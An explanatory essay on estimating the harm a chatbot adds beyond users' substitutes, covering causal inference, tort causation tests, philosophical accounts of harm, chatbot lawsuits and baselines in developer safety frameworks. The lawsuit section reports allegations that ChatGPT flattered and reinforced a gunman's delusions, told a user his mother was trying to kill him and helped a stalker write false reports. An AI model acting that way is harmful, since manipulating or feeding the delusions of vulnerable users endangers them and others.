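# Measuring the harm a chatbot adds beyond what its users would otherwise use

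## What marginal harm is and why the comparison decides the answer

The marginal harm of a chatbot is the difference between the harm that occurs with it and the harm that would have occurred if its users had turned to substitutes. A chatbot is a program, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that converses in ordinary language. People bring it medical worries, legal trouble, loneliness and much else, and some of them later come to harm. But most users had the worry before they opened the chatbot. Without it, they would have searched the web, posted on a forum, asked a friend or let the matter drop, and some people come to harm after each of those too. Counting the users who come to harm gives the chatbot's absolute harm. Measuring how much harm the chatbot added requires comparing it with what users would otherwise have done, and the choice of comparison can change the result from a large harm to a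 benefit.

An early definition of marginal risk in AI policy came out of the debate over open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defined the marginal risk of these models as how much they raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technologies such as web search. The paper surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, disinformation and bioweapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the same comparison for extreme risks and does not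 count a model as a heightened marginal risk if it is only about as effective as a search engine.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, express marginal risk as the risk of the new system minus the risk of the baseline, so a negative result means that risk has fallen. Much of the AI research concerns people who set out to hurt others, but the same calculation applies when the person harmed is the user. Epidemiologists and economists have long used this comparison to study medicines, diets and preschools, and most of the tools for making it come from them.

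### Potential outcomes and risk

A potential outcome is what would happen to a person under a particular option, whether or not they take it. The outcome, Y, is 1 if the person comes to harm and 0 if not. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain has a Y(chatbot), a Y(search), a Y(forum) and a Y(nothing), but we can observe only one of them.

Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, defines an effect as a contrast between the outcomes of two actions in the same subject, so it is meaningless to talk about the effect of one action by itself. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, but can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Greenland also counts doing nothing as an action, so "without the chatbot" is an incomplete description unless we specify what the person does instead.

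The description of each option also has to be specific enough that each person would have only one outcome under it. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Miguel Hernán and James Robins use the example of a heart transplant, which a patient might survive with one surgeon but not with another. "Using a search engine" is similarly vague, since it could mean glancing at the first result or spending an hour on hospital websites.

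Nobody can observe both Y(chatbot) and Y(search) for the same person at the same moment, so the effect on an individual generally can't be measured. The risk under an option is the share of a population who would come to harm if everyone in it took that option, and the difference between two such risks equals the average of the individual effects. A researcher can therefore learn the average effect by comparing two comparable groups, one using each option.

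The risk difference is one risk minus another, and the relative risk is one divided by the other. *Causal Inference* gives the example of an outcome that 3 people in a million would develop if treated and 1 in a million if untreated. The relative risk is 3, which sounds alarming, but the risk difference is 2 in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating the risk that AI adds in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Marginal harm is a risk difference, and multiplying it by the number of users gives the number of added cases. Studies often report only the relative risk, which can't be converted into cases without the risk in the comparison group.

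### The quantity to estimate

Users differ in what they would have done without the chatbot, so the comparison has to run person by person, each against his or her own substitute:

*marginal harm per user = average over users of [ Y(chatbot) − Y(own substitute) ]*

Sorting the users by substitute gives the same number in a form that is easier to work with:

*marginal harm per user = sum over substitutes of [ share of users with that substitute × (their risk with the chatbot − their risk with that substitute) ]*

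The shares are the substitute mix. Both risks in the inner bracket apply to the same people. For searching, the relevant risk is the risk among chatbot users who would have searched instead, which may differ from the risk among people who search today.

Kline and Walters (2015), in *Evaluating Public Programs with Close Substitutes*, used this decomposition on Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families. An earlier experiment had assigned places by lottery to more than 4,000 applicants and found small gains in test scores, which many people read as failure. Kline and Walters looked at where children went when they lost the lottery. An offer of a place cut the share of children in other preschools from 31.5% to 8.3% and the share in home care from 55% to 9.5%. So 34% of the children whom the offer drew into Head Start would otherwise have gone to another preschool. Attending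 Head Start raised first-year scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average, but the gain was large for children who would have stayed at home and small for those who would have gone to a similar preschool. Most older studies had compared Head Start with home care alone, which may account for part of their larger estimates.

### An invented example

This example uses an invented chatbot and invented numbers. One million people bring a certain need to the chatbot, and 12 per 10,000 of them come to harm, or 1,200 people. Without the chatbot, 50% of the million users would have used a search engine, where 10 per 10,000 come to harm. Another 20% would have asked on a forum, where 20 per 10,000 come to harm. The remaining 30% would have done nothing, and 6 per 10,000 people who do nothing come to harm. For simplicity, each option carries the same risk for every user.

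The risk under the substitute mix is 0.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 6 = 10.8 per 10,000, or 1,080 cases in a million people. The chatbot's marginal harm is therefore 1,200 − 1,080 = 120 cases. The result is very different if we assume that everyone would have chosen the same option.

| What the chatbot is compared with (invented numbers) | Risk per 10,000 without the chatbot | Relative risk | Cases the chatbot adds per million users |
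| :--- | :---: | :---: | :---: |
| Each user's own substitute | 10.8 | 1.11 | 120 |
| Nothing, for everyone | 6 | 2.0 | 600 |
| Search, for everyone | 10 | 1.2 | 200 |
| The forum, for everyone | 20 | 0.6 | −800 (prevents 800) |

The chatbot and its 1,200 cases are the same in every row. A critic could correctly calculate that the chatbot doubles the risk compared with doing nothing, and a defender that it prevents 800 cases compared with the forum. Only the first row reflects what this chatbot's users would otherwise have done, because only 30% of them would have done nothing and only 20% would have gone to the forum.

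The 120 additional cases are the net result of differences among three groups. The 500,000 people who would have searched have 100 more cases with the chatbot than they would have had by searching. The 300,000 who would have done nothing have 180 more, and the 200,000 who would have gone to the forum have 160 fewer. Because these differences partly cancel, the total is sensitive to how many users would have chosen each alternative. If 30% would have used the forum and 20% would have done nothing, the risk without the chatbot would be 12.2 per 10,000, and the chatbot would prevent 20 cases. A survey error about what one user in ten would have done could therefore make a harmful chatbot appear protective, or the reverse.

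Nutrition researchers face the same problem, because people who eat less of one food usually eat more of another. Tomova, Gilthorpe and Tennant (2022), in *Theory and performance of substitution models for estimating relative causal effects*, simulated diets with known effects on blood sugar. In the simulation, 100 kilocalories of meat raised fasting blood glucose by 0.16 mg/dL when it replaced fish and lowered it by 0.78 mg/dL when it replaced the average of all other foods. These figures aren't evidence about real meat, but they show that changing only the food being replaced can reverse the direction of an effect.

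The mix of alternatives can also change while the thing under study stays much the same. *How to Account for Alternatives When Comparing Effects* (Burde, Middleton and colleagues, 2021) compared two randomised trials of village classes in the same part of rural Afghanistan. The classes raised girls' test scores by 0.73 standard deviations in 2008 and by 0.35 in 2015. Between the two trials, the share of girls attending no school in the villages without the classes fell from 66% to 36%, partly because more of them were going to government schools. The classes appear to have worked even better in 2015 for girls who would otherwise have had no schooling, but there were fewer such girls. A figure for a chatbot's marginal harm also needs a date, because search engines, forums and people's habits change.

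### Gross and net harm

The 120 cases in the example are net harm, which is the number of people the chatbot harms minus the number it spares from harm. Gross harm is the first number alone, and it can be much larger than net harm. *Causal Inference* describes a made-up family of twenty Greek gods in which ten would die if everyone had a heart transplant and ten would die if no one did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would kill six who would otherwise have lived and save six who would otherwise have died.

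In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) show why harm might matter separately from the net effect. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients and two treatments that each leave 80% alive. The first cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Half of those it kills, or 10% of everyone treated, would have recovered without treatment, whereas the first treatment kills no one. The second also saves more patients who would otherwise have died (40% of those treated, against 30%), so both treatments have a net gain of 30 percentage points over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that, in general, the net effect equals expected benefit minus expected harm. They argue that doctors would prefer the first treatment, and they propose giving harm extra weight in such decisions. How much extra weight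 to give is a moral question that can't be answered from the net effect.

Gross harm is also much harder to measure, because it depends on how the same person would fare both with the chatbot and with their substitute. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that even unlimited experimental data usually cannot determine it, and works out the tightest limits the data allow. In the invented example, those limits are 120 and 1,200. At the low end, all 1,080 people who would have come to harm with their substitutes also come to harm with the chatbot, as do 120 others. At the high end, the two groups do not overlap, so the chatbot harms 1,200 people who would have been fine with their substitutes and spares 1,080 who would have been harmed.

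Dividing people into groups narrows the range. The searchers and the people who would have done nothing together have 280 extra cases, so the chatbot must leave at least 280 people worse off. The forum group has 160 fewer cases, so the chatbot must also spare at least 160 people. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) adds that two well-chosen groups are enough to reach the best available lower limit. Here, those groups would be the people who would have used the forum and everyone else.

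All of this concerns a single kind of harm. A chatbot may also save its users time or comfort them. A search engine or a friend would have provided some of those benefits, so that part has to be subtracted too.

### What an evaluator has to find

To calculate a figure like the 120, an evaluator needs a baseline, the mix of substitutes people would otherwise use, the risk the same people would face under each option, and the number of people who use the chatbot for that need.

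The baseline comes first because it determines which substitutes are available, including whether other chatbots are among them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) follows this order for dangers such as cyberattacks. It first estimates every step of a scenario without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. It makes an exception for scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control, because these have no version without AI to use as a baseline.

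Usage records alone do not reveal the mix, because it concerns what people would have done. The risks are also hard to measure, because people who choose a forum today may be in worse trouble than people who choose a chatbot. If so, anyone who simply compared the two groups would mistake a difference between the people for a difference between the tools. Statisticians call this error confounding.

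The number of users is usually the easiest of the four to obtain, and it strongly affects how large the result looks. A difference of 1.2 per 10,000 is too small for any user to notice or for a trial of a few thousand people to detect. Among a hundred million users, it would come to 12,000 cases.

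## What law and philosophy mean by causing harm

Lawyers and philosophers also ask what would have happened otherwise, usually to decide whether a particular act caused a particular injury. The comparison works well in most cases, but it gives odd results when something else would have caused the same damage anyway. This problem often arises with chatbots because much of what they tell people is also on the web.

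An invented case shows the difficulty. At two in the afternoon, Tom asks a chatbot how to bypass the safety cut-off on his gas heater, and the chatbot explains. He makes the change that evening, and carbon monoxide injures him during the night. If the chatbot had refused, Tom would have asked on a forum, and a member would have given him the same instructions by three o'clock. He would have made the same change that evening and suffered the same injury. Because the chatbot answered, he never visited the forum and nobody there gave him the instructions.

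### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an act causes harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. In the English case *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor declined to see a night watchman who was vomiting, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The doctor was negligent, but prompt treatment would almost certainly not have saved the man, so the judge held that the negligence did not cause the death. By the same test, the chatbot did not cause Tom's injury, because without its answer he would have used the forum's.

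The test fails when two causes operate together and each is enough to produce the harm, a situation philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose Tom had asked the chatbot and the forum at the same time, and had read identical instructions from both before he touched the heater. If either answer had been missing, he would have followed the other. So neither answer passes the test, and neither adviser is held responsible.

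Tom's original case is one of pre-emption, in which one cause produces a harm that a second cause would otherwise have produced. The legal scholar Richard Wright gives the example of a person shooting a man who is about to drink poisoned tea. Few people would accept the shooter's defence that the man was going to die anyway.

The watchman and the tea drinker would both have died anyway, but the arsenic killed the watchman, while the poison in the tea never reached its victim. Chatbot users can be harmed in either way. Some, like the watchman, have an illness that would have harmed them whatever they read. Others, like Tom, follow bad advice from the chatbot that they would have found elsewhere. The chatbot adds no marginal harm in either case, but the illness causes the injury in the first and the chatbot's advice causes it in the second.

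A lawyer can sometimes satisfy the but-for test by describing the harm more exactly. The shooter made the tea drinker die a few minutes sooner, and courts treat shortening a life as causing a death. That doesn't help with Tom, who would have been injured the same night without the chatbot. We could describe his injury as "an injury from following the chatbot's instructions", which could not have happened without the chatbot, but that description makes the chatbot a cause by definition.

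### Substantial factors and sufficient sets

American courts faced the problem of two sufficient causes in cases about fires. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine may have merged with another fire before it burned the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a material or substantial element in the damage, even if the other fire would have been enough to cause the damage by itself.

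The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, made "substantial factor" the general test but kept the but-for test as a limit. Conduct is not a substantial factor if the harm would have happened anyway, except where two forces are actively operating and each alone is enough to cause the harm. The exception covers the case where Tom reads both answers, but not the original case, because there the forum was only a possibility.

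California courts have long used the test, and many of the suits against chatbot companies are there. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) cites *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, the 1991 decision in which the state's Supreme Court adopted the test for negligence. A boy had drowned in a couple's care, and the jury found the couple negligent but did not find that their negligence was a "proximate cause" of his death. The justices thought that phrase might lead jurors to look for the cause nearest in time or space.

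California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor has to be more than remote or trivial, but need not be the only cause. An optional final sentence adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. Judges are supposed to leave that sentence out when there were two independent causes, each sufficient to cause the harm. Tom's claim might therefore depend on whether the judge includes it.

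The American Law Institute dropped "substantial factor" in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), partly because courts had used the phrase in so many ways. The new version makes the but-for test the general rule and adds a separate rule for multiple sufficient causes. Under the second rule, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a cause. This again covers the two answers that Tom reads together, but read literally, it leaves out the original case, because the forum never replied.

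The NESS test does cover this case. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the underlying idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959), and Wright developed and named it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985). Under the test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that were together enough to produce the harm. In Tom's case, the set contains the chatbot's instructions, his wish for more heat, his tools and the closed bedroom. The other conditions would not have been enough without the instructions, and the forum's reply can't replace the instructions in the set because nobody wrote it, so the chatbot's answer was a cause.

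When Tom reads both answers, we can form two sets, each containing only one of the two answers. Each answer is necessary to its own set, so both are causes. Under this test, the hospital is still not a cause of the watchman's death, because the arsenic was enough to kill him whatever the doctor did.

NESS can count many things as causes. Suppose Tom would have trusted the instructions only after seeing them in three places, and he saw them in five. No single source was necessary, but each belongs to a set of three that was just enough to convince him, so all five are causes. The *Restatement (Third)* accepts this reasoning but excludes liability for a trivial contribution to such a set.

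Applying the test also requires assuming a good deal about how people decide. We know roughly how much arsenic is enough to kill someone, but there is no comparable law for how much advice is enough to make a person act. We also have to know which process actually led to the harm. Conversation logs can help because they may show which instructions a user had before he acted, but they don't show how much those instructions influenced him.

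### Harm as being made worse off

Philosophers who write about harm usually ask whether an act left someone worse off. Richens and colleagues call the counterfactual comparative account the most widely accepted definition of harm. Under this account, an act harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it.

The account explains why a surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life has not harmed the patient overall, and it is very close to the comparison that defines marginal harm. But it has the same problem with pre-emption. Tom would have been just as badly off if the chatbot had not answered, so on this account the chatbot did not harm him. If he reads both answers, the account implies that neither the chatbot nor the forum harms him.

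Some defenders accept these verdicts and explain our discomfort in another way. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people can harm someone together even if none of them does so individually, and that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone. This is a good reply for the case in which Tom reads two answers side by side. It is less convincing for the original case, because the forum member did nothing and so the chatbot's developer is not part of a group of wrongdoers.

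The philosopher Ben Bradley concluded from such difficulties that the concept of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that we should replace. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and reply that the literature on harm had never used formal models of causation. Richens and colleagues also noticed that causation researchers had been working on the same puzzles about harm for years. Both groups wanted definitions precise enough for a machine to apply.

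### Default actions and default utilities

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual comparison but replace "had the act not been performed" with a chosen default action. For a medicine, the natural default might be a placebo. For a careless medical decision, it would be the standard clinical policy. They then measure how much better off the person would have been under the default, count the difference as zero if she would have been no better off, and average over what might have happened:

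*harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)*

Utility is a number for how well things go for a person. Tom's utility is 1 if he stays well and 0 if carbon monoxide injures him. If the default is that the chatbot refuses, he goes to the forum and still ends up with 0, so the harm is 0. If the forum had only a 90% chance of helping him, and he would otherwise have given up, the harm is 0.1.

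A different default changes the answer. If the default is a careful chatbot that would have refused and also explained how carbon monoxide kills, and that would have put Tom off the idea, the harm is 1. The formula handles all these cases correctly, but it doesn't determine which default is right.

This basic version therefore treats a plain refusal the same way the but-for test does. For more complicated situations, Richens and colleagues give a path-dependent version that can separate the harm caused through the chatbot's own answer from what the forum would have done.

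Beckers and colleagues begin instead with a definition of causation that can deal with pre-emption. It lets us hold some facts as they actually were while we change the act in question. In Tom's case, the relevant facts are whether the chatbot answers, whether the forum answers and whether he alters the heater. The forum answers only if the chatbot doesn't, and Tom alters the heater if either does. If we remove only the chatbot's answer, the forum answers and Tom is still injured. But the forum actually stayed silent, and if we hold that silence fixed while removing the chatbot's answer, he isn't injured. Under this definition, the chatbot's answer is therefore a cause of the injury.

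Their definition then compares the outcome with a default level of well-being, called the default utility. An event harms someone when it causes the outcome to fall below that level. If Tom's default is to be uninjured, the chatbot harmed him. Someone who thinks he was bound to hurt himself might set the default at the injured level, in which case the chatbot did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues regard this openness as a strength because it shows where people's views of harm differ.

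One of their examples closely resembles the arguments over chatbots. A system that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family points out that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital replies that the system was the best available policy, and that the only fair comparison is with what could have happened under that policy. Both sides can agree on every fact and still disagree about the default. The family of someone a chatbot failed could raise the same dispute, even if the chatbot reduces total harm.

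They also describe a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees whom a rebel group was about to kill. Most people would think the drone harmed the refugees, even though they would all have died anyway. The same reasoning applies to Tom's chatbot, which can cause harm even if that harm would have happened without it.

| Account | The forum would have answered an hour later | Tom reads both answers together |
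| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| But-for test | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Substantial factor, *Restatement (Second)* | Not a cause | Can be a cause |
| *Restatement (Third)*, read literally | Not a cause | A cause |
| NESS test | A cause | A cause |
| Counterfactual comparative account | No harm | No harm |
| Richens and colleagues, basic version, default of plain refusal | No harm | No harm |
| Beckers and colleagues, default of no injury | Harm | The two answers jointly cause the harm |

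### Why "it would have happened anyway" does not settle responsibility

For marginal harm, the only answer in the left-hand column is zero, because Tom's own substitute would have led to the same injury. A health agency therefore has good reason not to expect that restricting the chatbot would prevent his injury. This is a weaker reason to excuse whoever supplied the instructions, because the forum member could have made the same excuse by pointing to the chatbot, and several developers could each point to the others.

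The numbers can differ widely. In the invented example of a million users, 1,200 come to harm with the chatbot and 1,080 would have come to harm with their substitutes. Suppose that 300 of the 1,200 would have escaped harm with their substitute. Another 600, like Tom, followed bad advice that their substitute would also have given them. The last 300, like the watchman, had an illness that would have harmed them whatever they read. The chatbot also spares 180 people whom their substitutes would have harmed.

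The chatbot is then a cause in 300 cases under the but-for test and in 900 under NESS, while its marginal harm is 300 − 180 = 120 cases. A regulator deciding whether to withdraw the chatbot would weigh those 120 cases against its benefits, but the families of all 900 could have a complaint about what it said. Some courts accept a doubled risk as evidence that an exposure caused a particular person's illness, but the relative risk here is only 1.11.

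Courts also use a different comparison from marginal harm when they decide legal responsibility. To apply the but-for test in a negligence case, a court normally removes only the careless part of the defendant's conduct and keeps the rest. It therefore compares the chatbot with a more careful chatbot, whereas marginal harm compares it with search engines, forums and whatever else people would have used. For example, a user might tell a chatbot that he intends to hurt someone, and then do it, when a careful company would have alerted the police in time to stop him. A search engine would not have alerted anyone, so the chatbot's marginal harm may be zero. The company's failure could still be a but-for cause of the injury, though whether it had a duty to call the police is a separate question.

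Positive marginal harm doesn't establish responsibility either. The claimant in a negligence case also has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the harm was of a kind the law holds people responsible for. Hart and Honoré argued that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act, intended to exploit the situation, usually breaks the causal chain. So a chatbot could make crimes more common without its developer being the legal cause of any of them. Courts make exceptions, especially when the crime was the very danger the defendant should have guarded against.

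Whether a harm would have happened anyway can still affect the size of an award. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric* (1932), a boy lost his balance on a New Hampshire bridge, grabbed a power company's wire and died from the current. Without the wire he would have fallen. The court held that a jury could find the company liable, but that damages had to reflect the life the boy would have had after the fall. If the fall would have killed him, he had lost very little. The company would owe only for what it took from him, which is close to a marginal calculation for one person.

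### How lawyers argue causation in the chatbot cases

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced more than 50 lawsuits over consumer harm and deaths by September 2026, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. Thirty were new suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The substitution argument has been most prominent in the litigation over another shooting, which killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025.

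Vandana Joshi, the widow of one victim, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman in federal court in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT identified his guns from photographs, explained how to use them, described what makes a shooting national news and told him when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions over months of conversation, and that OpenAI failed to pass the conversations to a human reviewer. Joshi claims that the company's gross negligence and the product's design were each a "substantial factor" in the shooting.

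That wording may not let her avoid the but-for test. Florida's standard jury instruction on negligence defines a legal cause as something that contributes substantially to the harm, so that one can reasonably say the harm would not have occurred but for the negligence. A separate instruction allows for causes that act in combination.

Brown (2026), in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*, makes the substitution argument that the gunman could easily have found all the information through a basic internet search, and that a determined criminal won't give up because a chatbot refuses to answer. An OpenAI spokesman made a similar argument to the Associated Press, saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" and did not encourage illegal activity (PBS, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*).

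In court, the company has reportedly made different arguments. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes a later motion in which the company argued that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Information can be factual even if the gunman would not have found it elsewhere, and a court could accept the motion without deciding what he would have done with a search engine.

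Public availability answers some of Joshi's allegations better than others. A student at the university could have learned when the student union was busy by walking past it. The advice about the shotgun may not have mattered, because by her account the shotgun failed to fire and the gunman went back for a handgun. Under NESS, instructions for a weapon that failed to fire are not part of the set of conditions that caused any death, although advice about the handgun could be.

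But a search engine would not have flattered him for months, so anyone who claims that the encouragement changed nothing needs evidence about where else he would have found it. Joshi anticipates the comparison in her complaint, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to do more than a simple internet search. For the allegation about human review, the relevant alternative is a version of ChatGPT that would have raised an alarm. Brown replies to that allegation that mass reporting would flood the police with useless tips and endanger innocent people, which is an argument about what companies should have to do rather than about causation.

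OpenAI has asked the Florida court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. Joshi has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A survivor filed another federal suit in August 2026 (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Eight more states sued on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

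The suits over suicides raise a different causal problem, because many of them concern the effects of long conversations on a vulnerable person. In its November 2025 answer to the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death and said that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. This makes his case closer to the watchman's than to Tom's. The company was claiming that he was already in danger, so his parents have to argue that the conversations made the danger worse.

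Some of the alleged messages have no obvious equivalent on a public website. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT told him his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. He would not have found a web page saying this about his mother, but a friend or an online group might have fed the same delusion. Any substitute would have had to respond to him personally. OpenAI tried and failed to have the federal case dismissed or paused while a related state case went ahead.

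At least one plaintiff has argued that a chatbot added to the harm a user could otherwise have done. In April 2026 an anonymous woman sued OpenAI over a stalker who had allegedly used ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about her and sent them to her family and clients. In her complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says ChatGPT let him produce the documents at a "volume and speed" that would not otherwise have been possible. She thus concedes that he might have harassed her without the chatbot and claims only the extra harm. In Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, a lawyer not involved in the case calls the causation "very attenuated".

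The San Francisco Superior Court had 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families who do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

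A verdict about social media suggests how a California jury might approach claims that a chatbot caused harm. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a suit by a 20-year-old woman who said their platforms had damaged her mental health since childhood. Meta had argued that her difficulties came from her family life and other troubles, but the jurors decided that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. They awarded $3 million in compensation, assigning 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies said they would appeal.

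The jury's 70% and 30% are shares of responsibility between two defendants. They do not mean that 70% of the woman's suffering would have disappeared if she had never opened Instagram. She might have spent more time on YouTube instead. The jury did not have to work out how she would have fared with a substitute in order to find for her.

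## Choosing the world to compare with

In the invented example, people without the chatbot could search, ask on a forum or do nothing, but they had no other chatbot. The 120 added cases therefore come from a comparison with a world without chatbots. Today many of those people would use a rival chatbot, so the number would be different. The evaluator chooses the alternative world, called the baseline, and the best choice depends on the decision the estimate has to inform.

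### Four baselines and the decisions they serve

A baseline without any AI suits questions about the technology as a whole, such as whether a government should keep children off all chatbots. Evaluators often use a past year, such as 2023, as this baseline. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so millions of people were already using chatbots in 2023. That may not matter much for a study of biological weapons, if the models of that year gave little help with them, but it would make 2023 an unsuitable baseline for a study of loneliness.

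The world before AI can also differ from what today's world would be like without it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Anthropic compares progress with its earlier pace, so it would not count the threshold as crossed if progress merely kept that pace, even if it estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI tools.

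A baseline of today's world without one product, but with all its rivals, suits a regulator who might ban that product or a company that might withdraw it. A baseline in which only the previous version is available suits the decision to release an update, because most users would otherwise keep using the old one. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, give the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against the earlier version.

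The last option is to compare the product with a version that has stronger safeguards. This comparison shows a developer how many cases of harm those safeguards would prevent, and it is close to the one courts make in negligence suits.

Some more invented numbers illustrate how much the answers can differ. Suppose 60% of the million users would move to a rival chatbot with the same risk, 12 per 10,000, and the other 40% would split among search, the forum and nothing in the same proportions as before. The risk without the product would then be 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 10.8 = 11.52 per 10,000. Suppose also that the previous version had a risk of 12.5 per 10,000, and that stronger safeguards would lower the current version's risk to 9 per 10,000.

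| Baseline (invented numbers) | Decision it serves | Cases in the baseline world | Cases the current chatbot adds |
| :--- | :--- | :---: | :---: |
| No chatbots of any kind | Whether to restrict chatbots as a group | 1,080 | 120 |
| Rivals remain, this product is gone | Whether to withdraw this product | 1,152 | 48 |
| Users stay on the previous version | Whether to release the update | 1,250 | −50 (prevents 50) |
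| Same product, stronger safeguards | Whether to add the safeguards | 900 | 300 |

All these results are correct, so the developer could truthfully announce that its update prevents 50 cases while declining to add safeguards that would prevent 300.

The figure of 300 assumes that nobody leaves because of the safeguards. If a tenth of the users found them annoying enough to switch to the forum, where the risk is 20 per 10,000, the average risk would be 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 20 = 10.1 per 10,000, and the safeguards would prevent only 190 cases. An evaluator comparing two designs of the same product therefore still has to ask where users who leave would go.

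### When each product adds nothing and all of them add 120

If the same million users were divided equally among four chatbots, each with a risk of 12 per 10,000, each chatbot would have 300 cases among its 250,000 users. If a regulator banned one and its users moved to the other three, 300 of those users would still come to harm. Each chatbot's marginal harm is therefore zero, and so is the sum of all four. But if the regulator banned all four, people would go back to searching, asking on the forum or doing nothing, and the number of cases would fall from 1,200 to 1,080.

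The missing 120 cases appear only under a collective baseline, which removes all four products at once. Zero is still the right answer for a regulator considering a single ban, but adding the four zeros doesn't give the effect of banning all four products, because each was calculated with the other three still available. If the regulator banned the products one after another, the first three bans would prevent no cases and the last would prevent all 120. Averaging over every possible order assigns 30 cases to each product, which economists call its Shapley value. This is a reasonable way to divide the total, but it doesn't predict the effect of any single ban.

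A collective baseline can also help in judging a safeguard. A developer that adopts a strict safeguard alone may lose users to laxer rivals. A law that requires it for every chatbot prevents users from switching to a laxer one, although they can still go to the forum.

### What developers compare their models with

AI developers face the same choice in their published safety frameworks, which deal mainly with catastrophes, such as biological weapons and major cyberattacks, rather than everyday harm to users.

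Alaga and Chen (2025) reviewed these policies in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. They define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they used. That makes a statement such as "this model adds little risk" hard to interpret, because it could mean that the model is hardly more dangerous than a search engine or than another dangerous model.

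Williams and colleagues looked at comparisons with competitors in a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six referred to such comparisons, explicitly or implicitly: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

The most explicit clause is in the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.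 In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach. That August, it said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would develop the framework further.

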